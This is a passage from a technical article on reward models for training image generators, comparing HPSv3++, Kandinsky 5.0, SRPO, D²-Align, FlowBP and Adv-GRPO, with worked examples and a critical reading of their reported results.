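The projection subtracts the part of g_new that points against g_ref. With g_ref = (1, 0) and g_new = (−2, 3), the dot product is −2 and the projected gradient is (0, 3). The second weight still changes to fit the new pairs, but the first no longer moves in the direction that would harm performance on the old pairs. The protection is approximate because it holds only for very small steps and for the old pairs in the batch.

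The results below are accuracies on HPDv3 and on the two kinds of new pair.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | New aesthetic pairs | New text-following pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, moved to the newer Qwen3-VL network | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1 | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Full HPSv3++ | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Stage 1 cost about one point on HPDv3, so the scorer forgot little. But *HPSv3++* does not report the same training without the projection, so it is unclear how much the projection helped. For aesthetics, about 100,000 new training pairs brought the scorer only 0.2 points above the original HPSv3. (HPSv3's own score may be inflated here because HPSv3 helped to filter the test pairs.)

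### Adjusting the score to the generator and the training step

Most of the improvement came in the second stage, which gives the scorer two more inputs: c, an estimate of the generator's capability, and t, the progress of reward training on a scale from 0 to 1. A small network estimates c from the images, and the training code supplies t. Both adjust the scorer's internal features h using a technique called FiLM:

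h′ = γ(c, t) · h + δ(c, t)

The same image can therefore get different scores early and late in a run. But the scorer's weights stay fixed during the run, and t is only a counter, so the scorer is not updated on the generator's new mistakes.

The second stage trains on the aesthetic pairs and about 54,000 groups of images without human labels. Some groups come from generators of different strength and others from successive points in reward training. One loss term encourages a wider spread of scores within a group, and another ranks images from different generators.

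Accuracy on HPDv3, the headline result, then rose from 76.5% to 86.7%, a surprisingly large gain from a stage that used no new labels from HPDv3. The scorer may have learned to recognise images from stronger generators. The ranking pairs have no human labels, so their order presumably comes from the assumed strength of each generator, and many HPDv3 pairs also compare different generators. This would not explain why accuracy on the new text-following pairs, which come only from Qwen-Image, rose by 8.3 points when the stage's only human labels concerned aesthetics. The developers do not explain that gain either.

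HPSv3++ reached 76.3% accuracy on GenAI-Bench, another preference test, 5.5 points above HPSv3. It was slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on two older test sets, with 66.0% compared with 66.8% on ImageReward's, and 70.5% compared with the 72.8% that Ma and colleagues reported on PickScore's.

### Spread is not accuracy

The developers' main evidence of drift during training is the spread of scores within a group of images. As a generator trained, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. They interpret this as HPSv3 losing its ability to distinguish good images from bad ones and HPSv3++ keeping it.

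But reward training also makes the images more alike, as the developers acknowledge. Even a perfect scorer would give a narrower spread of scores if the images became more similar in quality. A wider spread also doesn't make a ranking more correct. If three images score 1, 2 and 3, doubling the scores doubles the standard deviation but leaves the order unchanged. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel the doubling.

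HPSv3++ has a wider spread partly because its training explicitly asks for one. One loss term sets a target for the spread relative to the stage 1 scorer:

target ratio = 1 + 0.4t

At the end of a run, when t = 1, the target is 40% above the stage 1 spread. The developers tested this by changing t from 0 to 1 while keeping the images fixed. The spread rose from 0.72 to 1.05 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.24 to 1.60 for SDXL and from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image. Since only t changed, the increase can't reflect new information about the images.

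Some evidence suggests that a scorer's spread is wider on familiar kinds of images. After stage 1 training on Qwen-Image's pictures, the average spread on such pictures doubled from 2.79 to 5.63. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, already familiar from earlier training, it rose only from 3.53 to 3.65. A narrow spread may therefore be a useful warning that images are too unfamiliar for the scorer to judge well. However, widening the spread directly did not improve accuracy. When the developers trained the stage 1 scorer to maximise spread, its HPDv3 accuracy stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps. Training it to minimise spread reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

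### What the new scorer did to generators

A better test is to train generators against both scorers, which the developers did for 500 steps with Flow-GRPO on three generators. Their main text emphasises GenEval scores, which don't measure whether the pictures look better. These scores also differ greatly from standard ones. The developers list untrained SDXL at 0.869, for example, while Kamath and colleagues list it at 0.535, so the scores are only useful for comparisons within the experiment.

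The fuller results include the aesthetic predictor, which neither scorer trained on directly. Step numbers are in brackets.

| Generator | Reward | GenEval: start, best, end | Aesthetic predictor: start, best, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947, 0.970 (500), 0.970 | 5.89, 6.02 (100), 5.99 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947, 0.976 (300), 0.968 | 5.89, 6.18 (300), 6.07 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870, 0.893 (200), 0.825 | 6.00, 6.51 (500), 6.51 |
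| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870, 0.908 (400), 0.903 | 6.00, 6.41 (500), 6.41 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869, 0.871 (100), 0.803 | unclear, 6.21 (100), 6.18 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869, 0.873 (100), 0.831 | unclear, 6.22 (100), 6.20 |

SDXL's starting aesthetic score is unclear because three of its four listed starting values are identical to Qwen-Image's, which looks like a copying error.

On Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ led to a higher aesthetic score than HPSv3 at every checkpoint. On FLUX.1-dev it finished lower, and on SDXL the two were almost equal. With HPSv3++, CLIPScore, a rough measure of prompt match, fell from 0.281 to 0.261 on Qwen-Image and from 0.271 to 0.246 on FLUX.1-dev, both larger falls than with HPSv3. The decline deserves attention, although CLIPScore may partly be penalising richer images.

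In the only human test, twelve annotators compared images from two trained versions of Qwen-Image for 100 prompts, choosing the image that matched the prompt better and had better overall visual quality. They preferred the version trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that the new scorer improves looks, but the test did not separate looks from prompt match or compare either version with untrained Qwen-Image.

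The new scorer's advantage also depends on how aggressively the generator is trained. The developers chose aggressive settings that made the visual differences easier to see, but they acknowledge that these settings also made both scorers easier to exploit. They report that the differences were less obvious with gentler settings, closer to the original Flow-GRPO ones. A team that trains more cautiously may therefore gain little from the new scorer.

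### A scorer made for one generator

A reward model does not have to work for every generator. Kandinsky Lab built one for its own image generator, using no new preference labels, as *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes. The lab had already fine-tuned the generator on 153,000 realistic images that annotators had selected for composition, lighting, colour and technical quality. It then assumed a fixed order of quality for each prompt:

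output before fine-tuning < output after fine-tuning < real image from the fine-tuning set

Pairs from this ranking trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer whether the first of two images was better. The reward is the model's probability of answering "yes" when the first image is the generator's and the second is the real image for the same prompt. Training used direct reward backpropagation through the last ten denoising steps, with the loss

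1 − P(yes) + 0.02 · KL

The KL penalty measures the distance from the fine-tuned generator. The lab also tried absolute scores and comparisons between two generated images, but found that comparing each image with a real one gave the best quality.

Training the scorer for too long can make its rewards less useful. As it trained, its scores on test images bunched more and more tightly around one value. Kandinsky Lab treated this as overfitting and stopped at 1,300 steps. If the scorer rated every generated image as worse than its real counterpart with near certainty, every reward would be close to zero, and the generator would learn almost nothing about which changes would help.

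This approach suits a developer with a chosen taste, because the fine-tuning images reflect that taste and the scorer learns from the generator's own faults. However, people still had to select those images, and the assumed order can be wrong for individual pairs. As with Ba and colleagues' assumed rankings, the scorer may also learn to recognise where an image came from, here perhaps from faint technical traces of generation unrelated to beauty.

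Kandinsky Lab illustrates the effect of reward training with images for three prompts, which become more realistic and detailed at each stage, but it reports no human test of the reward-training stage alone. Another round would need new examples for the scorer, because the generator no longer makes images like those the scorer trained on.

### The retuning cycle and its costs

Put together, offline retuning usually involves these steps:

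1. People compare recent images and find that the scorer prefers the wrong ones.
2. The team decides whether the images or its own requirements have changed, and rewrites the annotation instructions if necessary.
3. It collects prompts and generates several images for each with the current generator.
4. Annotators compare the images, and the team removes unreliable labels.
5. The team trains the scorer, often on a newer network, and mixes in old pairs to limit forgetting.
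6. It tests the scorer on old and new pairs that were not used in training.
7. It trains the generator again, chooses new settings for the KL penalty and stopping point, and has people check the results.

Labelling took the most work in the HPSv3 example. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, after passing a test based on the choices of 20 professional artists. The 652,000 newly annotated pairs in the training set would have required at least 5.9 million judgements. In two examples that Ma and colleagues print, the average judgement took 5.7 and 9.6 seconds. If those times are typical, 5.9 million judgements would have taken roughly 9,000 to 16,000 hours, not counting the pairs discarded for low agreement.

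Training a scorer can take little compute. Ma and colleagues used 48 A800 GPUs for HPSv3, but stage 1 of HPSv3++ took about two hours on eight H200s, or 16 GPU-hours. Generating the images probably took far more compute. *Kandinsky 5.0* gives 13 seconds per image for its 6-billion-parameter generator on one H100. At that speed, 1.1 million images would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, though Qwen-Image's speed will differ.

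Scorers can be trained with fewer labels. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 preference pairs for image generation and 30,000 for editing, which they estimate is 10 to 20 times less data than comparable scorers need. A larger vision-language model, given the human choice, wrote an explanation for each pair, and the scorer learned to write such explanations before giving its scores. It reached 69.8% on the text-to-image part of GenAI-Bench. The labels still mattered, since a version that copied the larger model without the human choices to guide it reached only 59.3%.

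Votes from public comparison sites can also serve as labels, and Arena trained a reward model on about 5 million of them. The generator itself still has to be retrained as the last step of the cycle.

### Does a new scorer only postpone exploitation?

In the earlier invented example, the scorer had seen images with saturations up to 1 and rewarded ever more saturation beyond that. If the team now labels images with saturations up to 2, the scorer learns that the rating peaks at 1 and then falls. A generator that follows the reward then stops near the peak and never reaches the unlabelled region above 2, so the new labels fix this fault permanently.

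But training can push many qualities too far, not just saturation. Once the reward for extra saturation disappears, the generator may score higher by producing sharper edges or repeated patterns that the annotators never saw. Retuning is then worthwhile only if the pictures improve enough before the next fault appears.

The FLUX.1-dev results fit this account. With HPSv3++, the GenEval score peaked at 0.908 at step 400, compared with 0.893 at step 200 with HPSv3. On SDXL, both runs peaked at step 100, but the later decline was smaller with HPSv3++. On Qwen-Image, the HPSv3++ run peaked at step 300 on GenEval, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, then declined on all three, while the GenEval score with HPSv3 was still rising at step 500. The peaks on Qwen-Image were higher with HPSv3++, but the decline began earlier. Step counts are an imperfect measure because one scorer may change the generator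 faster than another.

HPSv3++'s developers concede that generators can still exploit the model through subtle structural errors, highly repetitive patterns and images unlike those in its training data. *RationalRewards* shows Qwen-Image getting visibly worse as the reward from an ordinary single-score model keeps rising, though the evidence is a set of sample images.

Offline retuning always leaves a delay because annotators can label a new kind of fault only after some generator has produced it. If a new fault appears halfway through a training run, the reward model keeps scoring it wrongly until the next retuning, so some researchers update the reward model during training instead.

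## Can a reward model be steered with words instead of retrained?

PickScore, HPS and ImageReward receive the prompt along with the image, so the same image gets a different score when the prompt changes. A developer can therefore change what a scorer rewards by editing the prompt, without collecting labels or changing its weights. This is the idea behind Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), which Shen and colleagues at Tencent's Hunyuan group published in September 2025.

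SRPO is designed to solve two problems. The first is that teams that want photorealism or precise lighting have to keep adapting their reward models offline before training. SRPO addresses this with a relative reward, which compares an image's scores under a wanted and an unwanted description. The second is that direct reward backpropagation usually trains only the last denoising steps, where a generator can change little except texture and colour. SRPO's other component, Direct-Align, makes it possible to train at almost any timestep.

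### Recovering a clean image from noise

A reward model needs a finished picture, but at an early timestep the generator has only something close to noise. ReFL's one-step estimate of the finished picture works badly that early, and DRaFT's training becomes unstable when it covers more than about five steps.

Direct-Align starts from a finished image. The generator produces a clean image x_0 in the usual way, without storing gradients. The training code then draws random noise x_1 and blends the two into a noisy image x_t, as in ordinary flow-matching training. Because the code knows x_1, it can reverse the blend exactly:

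x_0 = (x_t − t · x_1) / (1 − t)

An exact reversal would teach the generator nothing, since the generator plays no part in it. Direct-Align therefore uses the generator's own noise estimate, n, for a small share δ of the noise, and the known noise for the rest:

recovered image = (x_t − δ · n − (t − δ) · x_1) / (1 − t)

Since x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1, this simplifies to

recovered image = x_0 + δ / (1 − t) · (x_1 − n)

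The generator's error, x_1 − n, is thus multiplied by δ/(1 − t). An ordinary one-step estimate is the case where δ = t. At t = 0.95, when the image is 95% noise, the one-step estimate multiplies the error by 19, while Direct-Align with δ = 0.025 multiplies it by 0.5.

For example, a pixel might have a clean value of 0.6 and a noise value of −1, which the generator estimates as −0.9. The one-step estimate of the pixel is then −1.3, too far from 0.6 to be useful, while Direct-Align recovers 0.55.

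In sample images from Shen and colleagues, the coarse structure is visible when Direct-Align starts from the noisiest 5% of the process, and by 25% the recovered image is almost indistinguishable from the original. The code supplied most of the information needed to recover the image, so this isn't evidence of a better generator. But it gives the scorer a clean image, and the gradient passes through the generator only once, which avoids the memory use and instability of long gradient chains.

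For each clean image, the code adds noise at several levels, recovers an image from each, and adds up the rewards. Late timesteps get less weight in this sum because they are the easiest to exploit.

### Subtracting an unwanted description

A CLIP-based scorer's output is roughly the dot product f(x) · C, where f(x) is the image's vector and C is the text's. Putting a control phrase such as "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt changes C, so it changes which images score well. Shen and colleagues found that this does steer the reward, but that the scorer's old biases remain. They therefore score each image with two descriptions, C1 for the wanted look and C2 for an unwanted one such as "CG Render", and subtract:

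relative reward = f(x) · C1 − f(x) · C2 = f(x) · (C1 − C2)

For example, suppose there are two features, realism and redness, and the scorer rewards redness whatever the description, so that C1 = (0.8, 0.5) and C2 = (0.2, 0.5). Image A is realistic with no red tint, and Image B is less realistic and very red.

| Image | (Realism, redness) | Score with C1 | Score with C2 | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
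| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The plain reward, which is the score with C1, is higher for B because of its colour. The relative reward uses C1 − C2, which is (0.6, 0), so redness no longer affects it and A scores higher.

The subtraction removes only what the two descriptions have in common. Suppose the scorer also associates photographs with warm light, which makes C1 = (0.8, 0.7). The difference is now (0.6, 0.2), so redness still raises the score. An image with realism 0.5 and redness 2 would score 0.7, more than A's 0.6. Training could therefore still end in red pictures, although redness adds less to the score than it would without the subtraction.

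The subtraction can also cancel useful preferences. Both descriptions contain the user's prompt, so if the user asks for a dog, an image of a dog scores higher on both, and the subtraction removes much of that gain. A realistic photograph of an empty beach might lose very little for leaving out the dog.

Shen and colleagues mention two adjustments that would keep some of the shared part. One is to give the reward and the penalty different weights. The other copies the formula for prompt guidance:

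f(x) · (k · C1 + (1 − k) · C2)

With k = 2 and the original numbers, the combined text vector is (1.4, 0.5). Image A scores 1.4 and image B scores 1.2, so A still ranks higher. Redness keeps its full weight of 0.5, but realism now outweighs it. Credit for the dog would also keep its full weight.

The full method computes the penalty by running Direct-Align in reverse. The code subtracts the generator's noise estimate from the noisy image for the wanted description (C1), as before, and adds it for the unwanted one (C2). The change of sign reverses the gradient, so the same training step moves the generator towards C1 and away from C2. Running it in reverse also lets the reward and the penalty act at different timesteps. Computing f(x) · (C1 − C2) directly gave slightly less realism and texture, but the results were still competitive, which matters for training methods that can't run in reverse.

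The aesthetic predictor takes no text, so words cannot steer it. For scorers that take only images, Shen and colleagues add a little noise to the image and subtract the noisy image's score from the clean image's score. They report that this also reduced reward hacking, and illustrate it with sample images.

### Realism ratings before and after

In the main test, every method trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. The 500 test prompts were the first 125 from each of the four categories in the HPDv2 benchmark. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators rated each image. The three middle columns give the share of ratings that were "excellent".

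| Training | Plain HPS score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

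Shen and colleagues report a 3.7-fold increase in realism. The rate rose by 30.7 points, which is 3.7 times the original 8.2%, so the new rate is about 4.7 times the old one. Likewise, the "3.1-fold improvement" in aesthetics means that the new figure is about 4.1 times the old one.

The most informative row is Direct-Align, which used the same scorer and nearly the same training procedure as SRPO, but with the plain reward. Its images were rated excellent for realism less often than those of the untrained generator, so training the early steps was not enough to improve realism. The relative reward made the difference, but the comparison has no version that adds the wanted words without subtracting the unwanted ones, so the subtraction's own contribution is unknown.

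The plain HPS score rose under every method except SRPO. Under SRPO it did not change, even though human ratings improved several times over, so anyone monitoring that training run with HPS alone would have missed the improvement.

With 2,500 ratings per generator, the gap between 8.2% and 38.9% is too large to be due to chance. The drop from 8.2% to 5.3% under DanceGRPO is less certain. If the five annotators usually agreed about an image, the 2,500 ratings would count as closer to 500 independent ones, and the standard error of that 2.9-point drop would be about 1.6 points.

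The rating rules make the size of SRPO's gain harder to interpret. For realism, annotators compared each image with the others and lowered its grade by one level for every fault on a list, which included oily surfaces, over-saturated colours, strange highlights on edges and overly even texture. An obvious fault meant a fail. HPS training tends to cause the listed faults, and SRPO was the only method in the test designed to remove them. The list is a sensible way to detect reward hacking, but it gives SRPO an advantage. Because the ratings were relative, including SRPO may also have lowered the other methods' grades.

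Only one of the four prompt categories asks for photographs, so a generator could score higher on realism by rendering anime prompts as photographs. The grading rules partly guard against this, because an image had to be rated "excellent" on every dimension, including its match with the prompt's content and style, to earn that grade overall. SRPO's rate of overall "excellent" grades was 29.4%.

Adding realism-related words to FLUX's prompts did not match the results of training it with SRPO. Shen and colleagues tested this on 200 photographic prompts and report that SRPO's images from the unmodified prompts were clearly better than the original model's images from the modified ones. They also report that SRPO outperformed FLUX.1 Krea, the model built to avoid the AI look, though SRPO used 50 sampling steps in that comparison and Krea used its default of 28.

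### The cost of a run

SRPO used 5.3 GPU-hours (ten minutes on 32 Nvidia H20 processors), while DanceGRPO used 480 (30 hours on 16 of the same processors). The ratio is about 90, higher than the paper's claimed 75-fold improvement in efficiency.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from backpropagation, since ReFL and Direct-Align use it too and also needed only 16 GPU-hours. According to Shen and colleagues, methods that use backpropagation change FLUX's images noticeably within 30 training steps, while GRPO needs more than 100. SRPO also updates the generator from one image at a time instead of a group.

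SRPO's developers say the negative reward removes the need for a KL penalty, and they saw no hacking with any of three scorers (HPSv2.1, PickScore and plain CLIP). But they trained for only ten minutes, which acts as early stopping because it leaves less time for over-optimisation to develop. A longer run, with human ratings at several points, would show whether the relative reward prevents the decline or training stopped before it began.

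A developer whose preferences change may care more about how little work steering takes than about the exact ratings. Switching from realism to a brighter or more painterly look takes new words and another short run, while offline retuning would also require new labels.

### Early steps, late steps and hand-set weights

The human test described earlier used Direct-Align without the discount on late timesteps. In that test, FLUX showed the most signs of hacking when only its late steps were trained. Training on the whole process also produced a considerable hacking rate, because it included the late steps.

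These rates are easy to misread because annotators had to mark the worst of three images as hacked, even if all three had only trivial faults. If one version improved, the other two would get more marks even though their images hadn't changed.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. When Shen and colleagues removed early-step training from their method, the images became less realistic and more prone to over-saturation. Removing the late-step discount produced over-saturated colours and unnatural textures.

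The method depends heavily on manual settings, and Shen and colleagues give advice on them with their published code. They recommend training on early to middle timesteps, because starting above 99% noise distorts the structure of images and training too late encourages colour hacking. The reward and penalty need separate discounts, with the reward slightly stronger in one place to protect the layout and the penalty slightly stronger in another to restrain colour. They also suggest that anyone reimplementing the method first switch off the penalty and check that reward hacking appears, as a sign that the code is working.

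So SRPO replaces retuning the reward model with choosing words and discounts. This takes much less work than collecting a million comparisons, but somebody still has to look at the pictures and decide when the settings are right.

### Training on real photographs

Direct-Align needs only a clean image to add noise to, which doesn't have to come from the generator. Shen and colleagues replaced the generated images with real photographs and reported another significant improvement in realism. Fewer than 1,500 photographs were enough for FLUX.1-dev. The variant is also faster, since the generator no longer has to produce an image before each update.

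It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the reward. Shen and colleagues observe that Direct-Align behaves somewhat like supervised fine-tuning, in that the generator learns to fit its training images. To separate the two effects, they repeated the training with plain CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1, and argue from the differences that human preference contributes something beyond the photographs. Their evidence consists of sample images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs, without a reward, would be a more direct control.

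Using photographs also means choosing a style through the choice of images, when the style was supposed to be set with words. Polished studio portraits and phone snapshots are both real photographs, but they would presumably push the generator toward different styles. Shen and colleagues released the checkpoint trained on generated images.

### Which words work

A control phrase can work only if the scorer has learned what the phrase means. Shen and colleagues counted the words in HPSv2's training prompts and found that frequent words gave much stronger control. "Painting" was the most frequent and gave the best results.

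Combining a rare word with common ones helped. The comic style used "anime", "comic" and "digital painting", and the Renaissance style added "oil painting" to "Renaissance-style". Even then, the user had to include the style word in the prompt after training to get proper Renaissance pictures.

"Cyberpunk" was the clearest failure. Training improved the images' atmosphere and realism but also produced grid-like artifacts. Annotators rated most of the results about the same as the original FLUX's on 200 simple photographic prompts, each with the style word added.

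Shen and colleagues attribute the grids to the word's rarity in the scorer's training data. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because similar patterns appear without any control words. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports grid-like reward hacking in long Flow-GRPO runs, where the artifacts faded in and out during training. Scorers of this kind may overrate grids in general, and a weak control phrase may not prevent the generator from producing them.

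Words that work for one scorer can also fail with another. The paper reports that PickScore converged faster and more steadily than HPSv2.1, with comparable visual quality. But according to the notes published with the code, the control words were designed for HPSv2.1 and may give worse results with PickScore. A team that changes its scorer may therefore have to search for new words.

A phrase may not affect the scorer's ratings in the way a person would expect. "Realistic" appears in captions of photographs, but also in captions of digital art that imitates photography. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some control texts, once encoded by the text encoder, may push training in an unintended direction. A developer could check a phrase beforehand by scoring pairs of images that differ in a known way, such as the same portrait with and without visible pores.

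### An outside test of SRPO

The human ratings all come from SRPO's own developers. The most detailed outside test is in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers from Tsinghua University and Alibaba trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward, to test D²-Align, a rival to SRPO. DeQA in the table is an automatic measure of image quality.

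| Training | Aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | DeQA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.417 | 1.670 | 0.310 | 0.315 | 4.456 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 6.068 | 1.664 | 0.361 | 0.293 | 4.400 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 5.888 | 1.703 | 0.367 | 0.283 | 4.432 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 6.614 | 1.533 | 0.296 | 0.302 | 4.357 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 6.450 | 1.771 | 0.343 | 0.323 | 4.484 | 0.636 |

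SRPO had the highest aesthetic score but did worse than the untrained generator on the other five measures. The lower HPS score is not very concerning because HPS was only weakly related to the human ratings. The drops in CLIPScore and GenEval are more worrying because they suggest that images match their prompts less well. Shen and colleagues had found a smaller drop on GenEval, from 0.678 to 0.665.

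SRPO's subtraction cancels credit for prompt content, which might explain part of this drop. When the same researchers added CLIPScore to the reward, SRPO's GenEval score recovered to 0.659. But DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which don't use this subtraction, lost far more on GenEval, so training against HPS must also lower the score by itself.

DivGenBench uses 3,200 prompts to test whether a generator can still produce different faces, styles, layouts and tones when asked. FLUX trained with SRPO scored higher than the original FLUX in every category except tone. Style coverage, for example, rose from 0.179 to 0.234, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 0.130. Tonal variety fell from 0.408 to 0.352 with SRPO and to 0.259 with DanceGRPO. A reward that favours one photographic look could plausibly narrow the range of light and colour in this way.

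The outside test therefore supports the claim that SRPO avoids the worst effects of ordinary HPS training, but it doesn't confirm the large gain in realism, because none of these automatic metrics measures whether a picture looks like a photograph.

Public votes don't settle the matter either. In October 2025, Shen and colleagues announced that SRPO ranked first among open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* has no entry under the name SRPO. It does list the two models that SRPO's developers used for comparison, with FLUX.1 Krea at 844 points and FLUX.1-dev at 841. That gap is well within the margin of error, so voters see little overall difference between them.

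### Learning the direction instead of choosing words

The D²-Align paper shows that words can correct a scorer. In one example, HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture made for a minimalist prompt, and adding "realistic" to the text lowered the score. The paper objects to choosing such words by hand because it is slow and the vocabulary may contain no word for the needed correction.

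Their method learns a vector b in the scorer's text space. If e is the prompt's vector, D²-Align computes

e₊ = normalise(e + b) and e₋ = normalise(e − b)

corrected text vector = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

It then scores the image against this corrected vector instead of e. With ω = 1, the corrected vector would be e₊, but the researchers use 1.5 to push slightly past it. Training has two stages. The first adjusts b while the generator is frozen, and b takes about 2,000 steps to become effective. The second trains the generator while b is frozen.

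As the table shows, D²-Align beat SRPO on everything except the aesthetic predictor. It also scored better on all four kinds of variety. In a separate comparison, the learned vector did better than hand-picked words such as "realistic" on every measure tested.

It is less clear why D²-Align works. The first stage chooses b to maximise the score of images that the untrained generator already makes, and nothing in that objective refers to bias or human judgement. b may move the text target towards those images, so that they would score well from the start and the generator would gain less by moving away from them. If so, D²-Align works partly as another restraint on the generator.

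It also gives up the main attraction of SRPO, which is that a developer can choose the direction. A developer who wants grainy snapshots has no way to ask for them. The two methods could perhaps be combined by starting from a chosen phrase and learning only a small correction to it.

### Other ways to reach the early steps

LeapAlign, one of Direct-Align's rivals, replaces the long generation path with two leaps. When Liang and colleagues trained FLUX with HPSv2.1 on GenEval-style prompts, LeapAlign reached a GenEval score of 0.742, compared with 0.710 for DRTune, the best of the older backpropagation methods in that test. They also found that LeapAlign changed the global structure of images substantially, which fits the idea that improving the layout requires training the early steps.

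Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, propose a further alternative called FlowBP, with some of the work done at Tencent Hunyuan. It generates an image normally and saves every intermediate state and prediction. It then repeats only a few selected steps with gradients switched on. In its simplest version, the finished image is the starting noise minus the sum of all the steps:

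x_0 = x_N − (h_1 · v_1 + … + h_N · v_N)

Here x_N is the starting noise, and v_i and h_i are the prediction and step size at step i. Because the repeated steps give the same values as the saved ones, the sum reproduces the image exactly, and the gradient reaches any chosen step, early or late. FlowBP trains on states the generator actually passed through, unlike Direct-Align, which creates its training states by adding noise to a finished image.

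FlowBP's three versions improved on earlier backpropagation methods on most measures across three generators. The paper cites SRPO as related work but leaves it out of its framework for unifying earlier methods, which covers ReFL, DRaFT, DRTune and LeapAlign. FlowBP and LeapAlign solve only the first of the two problems SRPO addresses. They optimise the reward faster, including any flaws in it. A relative reward could be added to either method, since it needs only a second text and a subtraction.

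### Words can't add what the scorer never learned

SRPO leaves the scorer's weights alone, so HPSv2.1 remains a fixed reward model in the sense used here. Changing the text selects a different combination of features that the image encoder already computes. If two images give the same f(x), every pair of descriptions gives them the same relative reward:

f(x) · (C1 − C2) = f(x′) · (C1 − C2)

The phrase "correct hands" won't enable a scorer to distinguish five fingers from six if it can't already do so. Words also can't recover fine skin texture that is lost when the image is shrunk for the encoder. A new generator may also produce faults that were absent from HPSv2.1's training data, with no suitable word to describe them to the model.

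Tencent's own practice suggests that steering supplements retraining. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the company put that generator through a round of GRPO-style training with proprietary reward models for aesthetics, distortions and other qualities. It then used SRPO in the final refinement, together with an in-house method that pulls the generator's output towards a set of high-reward images. The report describes training several reward models iteratively, each for a different aspect of quality.

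Shen and colleagues' plans for SRPO also involve retraining. They propose learnable control tokens, similar to D²-Align's vector, and a vision-language reward model fine-tuned to respond to control words. The fine-tuned model would give developers a richer vocabulary, but someone would first have to collect examples of what each word should mean.

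## Can the reward model be updated while the generator trains?

A fixed reward model that overrates saturated colours will overrate them as much at the end of a training run as at the start. Several recent methods keep training the reward model during the run so that it can learn from the generator's new mistakes. HPSv3++ instead keeps its weights fixed and takes the training step as an extra input.

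The idea of updating the reward model while the generator trains comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. In reward training, the reward model is the discriminator, so it needs reference images that already look right instead of preference pairs.

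### Why an exploit stops paying

If a discriminator trains on equal numbers of reference and generated images with the usual loss, its ideal score for an image x is

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_gen(x) are the probabilities of x among the reference and generated images. Suppose, for example, that 5% of the reference images contain a decorative glow, and that the scorer notices nothing else.

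| Generated images with a glow | Score with a glow | Score without a glow |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Images with glows get extra reward while glows are rare and lose reward once they are too common, so training pushes the generator towards glows in 5% of its images. A fixed scorer that rewards glows would push it towards 100%.

The formula measures how common a feature is, not how good it is. If 5% of the reference images showed six-fingered hands, the scorer would reward those hands too, until 5% of the generated images had them.

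### Adv-GRPO, step by step

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine an adversarial scorer with GRPO and call the method Adv-GRPO. They had noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality images. Their generator is Stable Diffusion 3, and another model, Qwen-Image, generated eight reference images for each prompt.

The first version starts with PickScore as the scorer:

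1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt, and the current scorer rates them.
2. GRPO converts the scores into advantages and updates the generator in the usual way.
3. The training code compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images.
4. If the generated images score higher on average, the code treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the scorer on both sets.

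The retraining minimises

−log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reference image scores 0.4 and a generated one 0.6, the loss is 1.83. Swapping the two scores reduces it to 1.02.

Training updates only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, at a learning rate 60 times lower than the generator's. This should preserve most of what PickScore learned from human choices, but it also limits the correction, because the last two layers cannot penalise a fault that the earlier layers do not detect.

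GRPO compares scores only within a group, so retraining the reward model helps only if it also lowers the scores of the most over-processed images more than those of the other images in the group.

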